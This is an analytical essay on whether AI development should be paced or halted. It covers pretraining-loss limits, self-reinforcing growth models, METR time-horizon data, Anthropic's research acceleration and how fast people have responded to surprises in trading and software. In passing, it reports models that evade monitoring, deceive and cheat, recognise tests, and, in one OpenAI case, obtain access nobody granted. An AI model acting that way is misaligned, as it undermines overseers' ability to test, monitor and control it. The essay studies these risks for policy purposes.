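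Kaplan's third worry is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models with bad aims. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

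Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. He compared 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released over 18 months. Among models with the same loss, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the scores of the best open models rose by 13.3 points a year. If the same held for the leading companies under a limit, a gain that used to take one year would take nearly two. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, and Kaplan's third point suggests a smaller slowdown, because companies would put more effort into the training that the limit did not cover.

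Pachocki acknowledges that his measure misses advances outside pretraining, and he proposed "other measurements" alongside it. Larsen and colleagues list further problems but would still support a limit on loss alone if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They think companies could improve the rules over time, and that an imperfect standard would make it easier to add others.

### The case for stopping

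Häggström answered Amodei's first essay by describing a driver near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that they can hardly see their own hand and have no idea where the edge is. He compared pacing to slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After the second essay, he wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He thinks the driver has to stop the car.

How much slowing down helps depends on how far the driver can see. If the driver takes one second to react and then brakes hard, cutting the car's speed by 8 metres per second each second, the car needs about 64 metres to stop from 90 km/h, 58 metres from 85 and 26 metres from 50. All three speeds are too fast in Häggström's fog. If the driver could see 40 metres ahead, slowing to 50 km/h would be enough, but slowing to 85 would not.

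Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares give reasons to think that people cannot see far ahead. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that steady progress can cross a threshold beyond which its effects change completely. A nuclear chain reaction works this way. Let *k* be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. A million neutrons become

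1,000,000 × *k*^1000

after a thousand generations. If *k* is 0.99, about 43 are left. If *k* is 1.01, there are about 21 billion. A little more uranium is enough to move *k* from one value to the other, and the underlying process stays the same.

Physicists can calculate where that threshold lies. Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody can do this for AI, because nobody knows exactly which change gave humans their general intelligence. A model three or four times larger might be enough, or AI might need a new architecture and another decade of research. They also suggest that one missing ability, such as long-term memory, may be holding AI back, and that progress would jump once somebody supplied it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky making a related point about Pachocki's graph, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at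 which level of loss.

None of this shows that a threshold is close. Yudkowsky and Soares note that AI had some knowledge of language and science from the outset, so the steps that transformed human life may not have the same effect on AI. Their argument is stronger against plans to wait for a clear sign of danger. If bacteria in a dish double every hour, the colony takes a day or two to become visible, and then only hours to cover the dish.

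They argue against building superintelligence because they believe that an AI much better than people at predicting and steering the world would kill everyone, whether it reached that level quickly or slowly. Their reason for acting soon is that AI's abilities might jump suddenly at some threshold.

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, and pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law. The magazine Reason reported in November that Casar had made a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress.

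### Rivals and lost benefits

Amodei describes halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and he thinks it is possible to build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He considers even a six-week delay a substantial sacrifice, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

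His other reason is AI's potential benefits. In the September essay he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and that his own father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a delay would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Suppose a year's delay would lead to 30 million such deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, it would have to lower the chance of human extinction by about 0.4 percentage points to save as many lives as were lost, even leaving out future generations. Someone who accepts these figures and opposes a delay must think it would reduce the risk by less than that.

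Häggström rejects competition from rivals as a reason not to slow down. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid it, whatever others do, and he objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait without guarantees from competitors. Lifland also favors stopping, but he takes the rivalry with China seriously. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

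According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei thinks the United States can take reasonable precautions despite competition with China, because it has a large enough lead and other ways to hold China back. But a lead allows a slowdown only until the other side catches up. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so he expects it to require an international agreement.

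### What people would learn in the extra time

The disagreement between Amodei and those who want to stop is largely about what people can learn while AI continues to advance. If researchers learned from a year of work on current models how to recognise a dangerous capability gain or monitor a more capable agent, slowing down would let them find the limits before reaching them. If nothing they learned carried over to the next generation, the same danger would arrive a year later.

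Current models can probably teach researchers something, since they already deceive people, cheat and attack computers. But Amodei's comparison with bacteria may apply again, because a method that works on today's models could fail on a superintelligence that differs from them as much as they differ from the models of 2023. Pachocki himself expects models to get better at recognising tests, and the main ways of auditing alignment to become less reliable as loss falls.

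His proposal at least ties further progress to knowledge, but someone has to decide when people know enough. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that there is no known way to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, even if resuming is safe. Developers could still agree on a milestone for monitoring. Meeting it would show that they had built a better monitor, but they would also need evidence that the monitor worked on models more capable than any they had tried it on.

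A complete halt avoids this difficulty for as long as it lasts, because it can keep people safe from future models even if nobody learns anything. But that protection depends on every company and government able to build such a system complying. Researchers could also use the time to study existing models, though they could not observe the next generation.

Both approaches can make later progress more sudden. If companies stop training stronger models but continue to look for better training methods, they accumulate unused improvements, which Larsen and colleagues call an *overhang*. A company that broke the agreement, or a rival that stole the methods, could then catch up very quickly, and people would have less warning than under steady progress. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on new pretraining methods as well as the training itself. Even without that restriction,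 they favour the delay, because the time gained now may be worth more than the time lost later, and the limits might last or be lifted gradually.

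## Whether capability could rise faster than people can respond

An overhang could make progress sudden, but progress could also speed up without a pause if each improvement in AI made the next one come sooner. A response that is fast enough this year might then be too slow next year.

### Steady and self-reinforcing growth

An ability that grows exponentially takes the same time to double however high it already is. The time it needs to reach a level *K* times higher is

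time = doubling time × log₂ *K*.

An ability that doubles every 3.6 months grows fourfold in 7.2 months and a thousandfold in about three years. If people need two months to respond, the ability grows by about 47% in that time, and that percentage will be the same next year.

In self-reinforcing growth, a higher level of ability also makes the ability grow faster in percentage terms. If *x* is the level, a simple formula for this is

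d*x*/d*t* = *k* · *x*^(1+*e*),

where *k* is a constant and *e* is the strength of the feedback. With *e* = 0 the growth is exponential. Otherwise, the time to get from *x* to 2*x* is

(1 − 2^(−*e*)) ÷ (*k* · *e* · *x*^*e*).

Doubling *x* multiplies this by 2^(−*e*), so each doubling takes 2^(−*e*) times as long as the last. With *e* = 1 and a first doubling of 4 months, the next ones take 2 months, 1 month, two weeks and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit within 8 months of the start, when the formula gives an infinite level. In reality, something the formula leaves out would have to slow or stop the growth before then. If *e* is negative, each doubling takes longer than the last.

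The table gives the number of months needed to reach each level when the first doubling takes 4 months:

| Level reached | *e* = −0.5 | *e* = 0 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 times | 9.7 | 8 | 6.8 | 6 |
| 8 times | 17.7 | 12 | 8.8 | 7 |
| 16 times | 29 | 16 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| 1,024 times | 299 | 40 | 13.2 | 7.99 |

The columns are identical after four months. After six, ability has grown fourfold with *e* = 1 and 2.8-fold with exponential growth, so testers would have to detect a 1.4-fold difference to tell the two apart. The explosive curve goes to infinity only two months later.

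A developer's early experience could also mislead it. With *e* = 1, the ability rises by only a third during a two-month response that begins at the start, which is less than under exponential growth. It triples during a two-month response that begins in month five. A response that begins in month six is too late, whatever level of ability is dangerous.

### What decides between them

Better AI can speed up AI research, but new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Suppose AI does all the research, so that research effort is proportional to *x*, and each doubling of *x* makes the next percentage gain 2^*b* times as hard. The growth rate is then proportional to *x* ÷ *x*^*b*, which gives *e* = 1 − *b*. The last column of the table is therefore an extreme case, in which ideas never get harder to find (*b* = 0). If *b* is more than 1, the growth rate falls as AI improves,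 even though AI does all the research.

Forecasters usually put this in terms of a ratio called *r*. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a common way to estimate it:

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs.

In the simple model above, *r* is 1 ÷ *b*. If efficiency doubles twice while research inputs double once, *r* is 2 and *e* is 0.5. Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 and slows when it is below. Davidson illustrates this with curves that begin when AI takes over software research, assuming the amount of hardware stays fixed. The curves with *r* above 1 shoot upwards within 5 to 8 months, and the others flatten out.

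Estimates of *r* from past data may be too high. Some new methods help large models much more than small ones, and companies have been training larger models every year. Once AI does the research, algorithms might improve much faster than anyone can build chips, so new methods would not get this extra help from growing models. In an example with invented numbers, Davidson describes a company that trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match that model, so efficiency rose 3.3-fold. With only as much computing power as in 2025, the gain might have been 2.5-fold.

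Davidson thinks the correction is probably small. But in his example it lowers the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter. That would reduce an *r* of 1.2 to 0.9, and progress would slow down instead of exploding. He asks AI companies to publish the real figures.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so progress speeds up by less than their productivity does. Earlier in 2026, Todd collected estimates of both effects in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, thought AI was making researchers about 1.6 times as productive, and Todd calculated that this would make progress 1.2 times as fast. In a survey at Anthropic, the average estimate of the productivity gain from its new model, Mythos, was 4 times. Anthropic estimated that this gain would less than double the speed of progress.

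Greenblatt's and Todd's figures fit a rule in which the speed of progress rises with productivity to the power of 0.4. Under that rule, researchers would need to be 5.7 times as productive to double the speed of progress. Todd distrusted the survey, which was informal and drew mostly on heavy users of AI. METR had also found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. The two estimates of overall speed still call for quite different plans, because a doubling time of 4 months would shrink to 3.3 months if progress became 1.2 times as fast, but to 2 months if it became twice as fast.

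### The length of tasks AI can do

METR measures a model's *time horizon*. It times human experts on a set of software tasks and finds the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used 228 tasks and found shorter doubling times in more recent periods:

| Period | Doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (95% interval 107 to 161) |
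| Since 2024 | 89 days |

At face value, the trend in AI time horizons is speeding up, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives a reason for caution. Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that every tenfold increase in task length is equally hard for AI. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

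GPT-4, from early 2023, had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes, so models crossed the easy stretch in the next two years. That could explain part of the apparent acceleration since 2023, but it can't explain the growth afterwards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later, had one of 320 minutes. Between those two models, the horizon doubled every 3.7 months, and all of that growth was beyond the easy stretch.

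The growth rate is also more certain than the horizons themselves. METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts in which the people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Errors that affect all models alike largely cancel out when estimating the growth rate, but they still matter when a developer wants to know whether a model has crossed a fixed level.

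METR published new measurements of public models on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities were still growing exponentially.

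The models did worse on tasks that needed judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The feedback depends on judgment because someone has to decide which experiments are worth running. If AI speeds up the coding but people still have to choose the research directions, human judgment could limit how fast the research moves.

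Ordinary work inside AI companies is also much harder for models than the test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from OpenAI and Google with the test trends. Naam extrapolated from those trends that, at the beginning of September, AI could complete tasks that take people 26.7 hours with an 80% success rate. That length is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate for real research tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did.

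Naam's comparison is good evidence that AI won't take over research as soon as the test scores suggest. It is less reassuring about hacking, because an attacker usually finds out at once whether an attempt has worked. That makes breaking into a computer more like METR's tidy software tasks than like months of research with unclear goals.

### The speed of research at Anthropic

METR also looked for an acceleration inside Anthropic, which gave METR's researchers access to internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, and let them interview staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought help from AI accounted for much of the increase.

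Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that was not public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but it added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both quite uncertain how to combine it.

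The factor of two matters because Anthropic uses it as a threshold for automated research. In August the company said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

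This is a real example of the measurement problem from the growth table. The company's staff had all the data but still could not say confidently which side of the line they were on. METR's review appeared on 5 November, almost four months after the date of the models it assessed. At recent rates, a time horizon roughly doubles in that time.

Faster progress at one company does not prove that AI is improving itself. The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's index of test results, began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's running thread, argued after METR's report that OpenAI's models had caused that change. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. So each company may have had a single speed-up when it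 began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, with Anthropic about a year behind. Nobody credited AI assistants with the speed-up at OpenAI, because the assistants were not good enough at the time.

Another reading combines a jump with a steeper trend. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models and found that the data fit a substantial one-off improvement with Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR's assessment counts against a jump without a steeper trend.

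A switch to a better training method would double the speed of progress once, after which it would continue at the new rate, whereas feedback would make progress keep getting faster. Nostalgebraist found roughly straight lines on both sides of each break, which favours the training-method explanation, but there are so few data points after Anthropic's break that a curve could easily go unnoticed.

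*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) considers what the finding would mean for each step of the feedback. AI's useful research work seems to have grown much more than Davidson had expected given the improvement in its test scores. Progress roughly doubled in speed, although Anthropic's training compute was not growing any faster. That counts against the most extreme view of the compute bottleneck, which holds that extra research work hardly helps. It does not test the more moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that a shortage of compute would eventually cap progress at several times today's speed.

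He also noted that if AI did not cause the speed-up, some of it probably came from ideas being easier to find than people thought, which would also raise *r*. This would not follow if something else had suddenly increased, such as hiring or computing power for experiments. He became more confident that progress will accelerate once AI does all the research, but concluded that "It could still go either way."

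### The fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI's data on pretraining loss seem to show the sharpest acceleration of 2026. OpenAI tested 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

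A fall of 0.022 raises the probability a model typically gives to the correct next token by about 2%, and a fall of 0.156 raises it by about 17%. The factor of seven is approximate. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a report from a Swedish news site, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The faster period also covers less than a year.

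The measurement has known weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of unseen text is small, and according to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph does not correct for this. The newer method uses fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress before 2026. That would make the later speed-up look larger than it was, but it would not have created the break in February, which came long after the switch.

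Another limitation is that the graph plots loss against time. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see it plotted against the computing power used in training. This would help separate gains from better methods from gains due to larger training runs, which a company can do without any help from AI.

The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that delayed research and unused computing power explain most of the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In about March 2026 it finished a model called Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the company had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply that research in several large training runs over five or six months, using computing power it already had. Gw does not claim to know that this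 happened, but treats it as the explanation to prefer unless someone offers a better one.

Catching up can look like acceleration. Suppose a company does enough research to lower its models' loss by 0.05 each year, but for two years none of the improvements reach a finished model. In the third year, all three years' improvements do. The recorded falls are then 0, 0 and 0.15, although the research never got any faster.

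The delay fits the graph well. Mowshowitz points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. An abrupt change in a single month also looks more like a backlog clearing than like AI assistants gradually becoming more useful. But gw's account concerns only OpenAI, and according to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, though less clearly. The two companies used different test data, so their curves can't be compared directly.

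If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, but if AI assistance is the main cause, the fall should continue or get steeper. The next few large models should therefore be better evidence of the cause than another analysis of the first 13.

The faster fall would matter for safety even if a backlog caused it, because anyone who had planned a two-month response based on the trend from 2022 to 2025 would still have faced it. A backlog could build up again at any company whose training runs disappoint for a while, so slow progress in its finished models is weak evidence that the next one will be only slightly better.

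#### Why other measures show no break

Techkoll reports that neither ECI nor METR's index, MCI, shows a break in early 2026. If models became better at prediction seven times as fast, their test scores might also have started to climb faster. In a note on 5 December 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR discussed why they did not.

The note suggests that models also differ in how well they use additional output, for instance by writing out long chains of reasoning. Both indexes let models use output flexibly, so a model can score higher without predicting text any better. From 2024, OpenAI's models got much better at reasoning while their loss hardly moved, and in 2026 their loss began to fall quickly. Together, these two kinds of improvement could have produced steady growth in the scores.

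METR offers this only as a possible explanation, and its notes get less review than its research reports. The explanation fits what Kaplan found at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning raised test scores a lot but barely changed the loss. If it is correct, AI as a whole did not start improving seven times as fast in February. But the steady scores would depend on one kind of progress slowing as the other sped up, which isn't guaranteed. If both were fast at once, the scores could rise more steeply as well.

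### The record of forecasts

People could plan for faster progress if they could predict it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Less than two months later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already seemed much too low, because METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

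METR's 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of about 12. At the lower end, the new model was hardly better than the old one, and at the upper end it had already exceeded Cotra's 80th percentile forecast for December. She did not take the estimate literally, but she was revising her forecast because of the model.

People can also miss a change in the trend while it is happening. Todd notes that, according to Epoch AI, AI began to improve faster in early 2024, just when people were saying that gains from pretraining had stalled.

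Forecasts have also been too high. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, implied horizons more than 100 times as long as those Naam found in OpenAI's and Google's own work. Cotra's forecast was about performance on tests, while *AI 2027*'s was about AI's ability to do messy research, so forecasts may continue to err in both directions.

Estimates of when AI will take over AI research vary. One of METR's *Notes*, from February 2026, describes a simple model by Thomas Kwa in which AI automates 99% of AI research in about 2032. A few months later, Todd thought that existing trends would probably lead to "something like AGI" and self-reinforcing progress in three to four years, or in one to two if progress was accelerating. After METR's November assessment, Davidson moved his expectations strongly towards an earlier date.

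A safety plan needs to work even if the fast end of a forecast's range is right. Because Cotra's forecast for software tasks looked too low within two months, a developer has reason to extend the fast end further than forecasters do, especially for hacking, though a few misses are too little evidence to determine how much further.

### Jumps within hours or days

The growth in 2026 took place over months. The models in these comparisons came out weeks or months apart, so we cannot tell from their scores whether an ability rose steadily between releases or appeared within hours.

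Mythos is the closest thing on record to a sudden jump in capability. It made about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own index, although outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch's index. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance or an unusually large increase in computing power, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use as the previous model. Someone relying on the trend would have had four months less warning than expected. That is a serious loss for a plan that takes months, but it is little evidence of how much capability could rise in a single day.

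METR's graph offers a little evidence about shorter periods. It includes unreleased Anthropic models that share dates with public ones, and dprkay thinks models with the same date are versions of the same pretrained model. These models differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. If dprkay is right, the later stages of training made only a modest difference in these cases.

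Feedback through training also takes time. According to gw, outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months. With the same hardware, a company could cut a 100-day run to one day only if its methods became a hundred times as efficient. Even if efficiency rose tenfold each year, a rate Davidson has heard rumoured, this would take two years, and the company would have to use the whole gain for speed instead of better models. Accelerating research could shorten the two years, but people would see the runs getting shorter before they reached one day.

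The growth formula leads to a similar conclusion. With *e* = 1 and a first doubling that takes four months, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The level doubles seven times, over almost eight months, before a doubling takes less than a day. Anyone who measures such growth accurately enough gets an early warning, although most of the change comes at the very end.

Smooth progress can also produce an abrupt change in what an agent achieves. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the attack in 12% of attempts. At 95% per step it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. A test that records only whole attacks would show a leap even though reliability at each step rose gradually, which is a reason to test the steps separately. The leap still takes as long as the improvement in reliability, so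 it is no reason to expect a jump overnight.

The most plausible quick gains need no training. Within minutes, a developer can give an existing model new tools or more time to think, or run thousands of copies of it. Epoch AI compared four measures of capability and found that three had accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived, but the fourth, based on a test called WeirdML, had not. WeirdML allows no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, and Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on such restricted conditions. If so, part of what newer models can do depends on the tools and the number of attempts they get.

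A developer can test how a new tool affects a model's capability before granting access to it, so it can prepare for many of these gains however quickly they come. It loses that chance to prepare when outside users find a better way to use a released model, or when an agent obtains access that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's model did at Hugging Face.

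## How quickly people have noticed and acted in practice

If a capability gain comes as a surprise, safety depends on how quickly people respond. Noticing, deciding or acting can each take up most of the response time. Automated trading provides good records of how quickly people respond to surprises, because exchanges log trades to the second and regulators investigate large losses.

### 45 minutes at Knight Capital

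Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares. In late July 2012 it began installing new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician did not copy the new code to one of the servers, and nobody checked. That server still had a routine that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A change in 2005 had accidentally disabled the part that stopped the routine once it had filled an order.

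At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's systems began sending staff automatic emails about the error, and it sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, the faulty server turned 212 customer orders into millions of new ones. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders, and by then it had traded 397 million shares by mistake. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

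People noticed quickly once the market opened. Senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts, but that account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't tell where the position came from. Knight had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and its technology team looked for the cause while the orders kept going out. The team made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old routine on those servers too.

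Knight therefore seems to have spent most of the 45 minutes working out what was wrong. An automatic limit would have worked without a diagnosis. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of almost $2.5 million a second, to about $6.65 billion. At that rate, a working limit would have stopped the orders in about a second. One of Knight's trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies if they lost too much money.

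### The Flash Crash and automatic halts

An automatic safeguard did better during the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official timeline. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a fund company started a program to sell about $4.1 billion of E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, at any price. By 2:45 it had sold nearly half of the contracts, and buyers' orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

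At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still place or withdraw orders during the pause, and the exchange restarted trading with an auction. Prices stabilised and soon began to rise.

Stopping the market crash of 6 May 2010 did not require anyone to understand it. The full official findings came 147 days later, on 30 September, according to the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) from the CFTC, the regulator of US futures markets.

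The pause covered only the futures, and many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some shares, but according to CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange, orders then went to other markets. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent 104 seconds after New York slowed trading in them. The markets later cancelled trades like these, but irreparable harm can't be reversed in this way.

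In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule to close this gap. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, every US exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

Another rule halts the whole US stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close. It took effect four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. On 16 March the index had fallen that far one second after the market opened, too quickly for a committee to decide on a halt. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), in which the exchanges assessed their own rules, concludes that the halts calmed the market. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, a separate study of the same four halts, found that prices were more volatile just after reopening but that the halts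 helped overall. The halts did not address the pandemic itself, and the index still closed between 5.2% and 12% lower on each of the four days.

Automatic safeguards can also trigger one another. On 24 August 2015, some delayed the start of trading in many shares. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, funds that held those shares then fell rapidly in price, which quickly led to 1,278 more trading halts.

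### Faults in Claude

People may take weeks to notice a fault in an AI model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that on 5 August 2025, an error at the company began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which made some answers worse. Users started complaining in early August, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, and around the same time it introduced two more faults.

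A routine change on 29 August made the first fault worse, and at its peak two days later the fault affected 16% of requests. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and finished installing it on its own services on 16 September. One of the later faults occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. After eight days, Anthropic reversed the change that had caused it.

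A slight drop in quality is harder to spot than stray Thai characters. If 5% of answers are normally poor and a fault spoils 0.8% of all requests at random, the share of poor answers rises to about 5.8%. A tester would have to grade roughly 3,300 answers for that rise to be twice the typical random error in the measurement. Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the company's engineers could read.

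These faults affected a product with millions of users, some of whom complained. A gain in a dangerous ability might not prompt complaints, because most users would never see it and those who did might want to keep it.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

Repairing a problem can take much longer than noticing it. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its models so that they can find flaws in important software before attackers do. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. VulnCheck, a security company critical of the project, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed by 2 November, and only 15 of those fixes had appeared since 8 September (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few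 Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the same count included 4,866 more flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to the software's maintainers.

Anthropic (2026) gives a higher number of repairs on its own dashboard. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied down the dashboard's figures in May, which makes it possible to see how the backlog grew:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
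|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers received about 21 reports a day over this period and patched about three flaws a day. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if nobody sent them another report.

The backlog overstates the danger, because many of the reports are wrong or describe minor flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, had assessed 34 reports from Anthropic by early November. He found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low in severity. VulnCheck knew of only two flaws credited to Anthropic that attackers had used, out of 442. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own products.

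Still, people are clearly the slow part of the process. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had been able to check only about 6,000 by hand. The company now also lets maintainers request scans and sort through the results themselves, which moves some of the checking to people who were already busy. AI made finding flaws much faster in this case, and most of the delay moved to deciding which reports were real and fixing the software.

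### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Governments have begun to set deadlines for AI companies to report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report such incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice gives specific times. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also set reporting deadlines.

| Place | Deadline for a first report |
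|---|---|
| European Union (code of practice) | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, 15 days for other serious harm |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | 72 hours |

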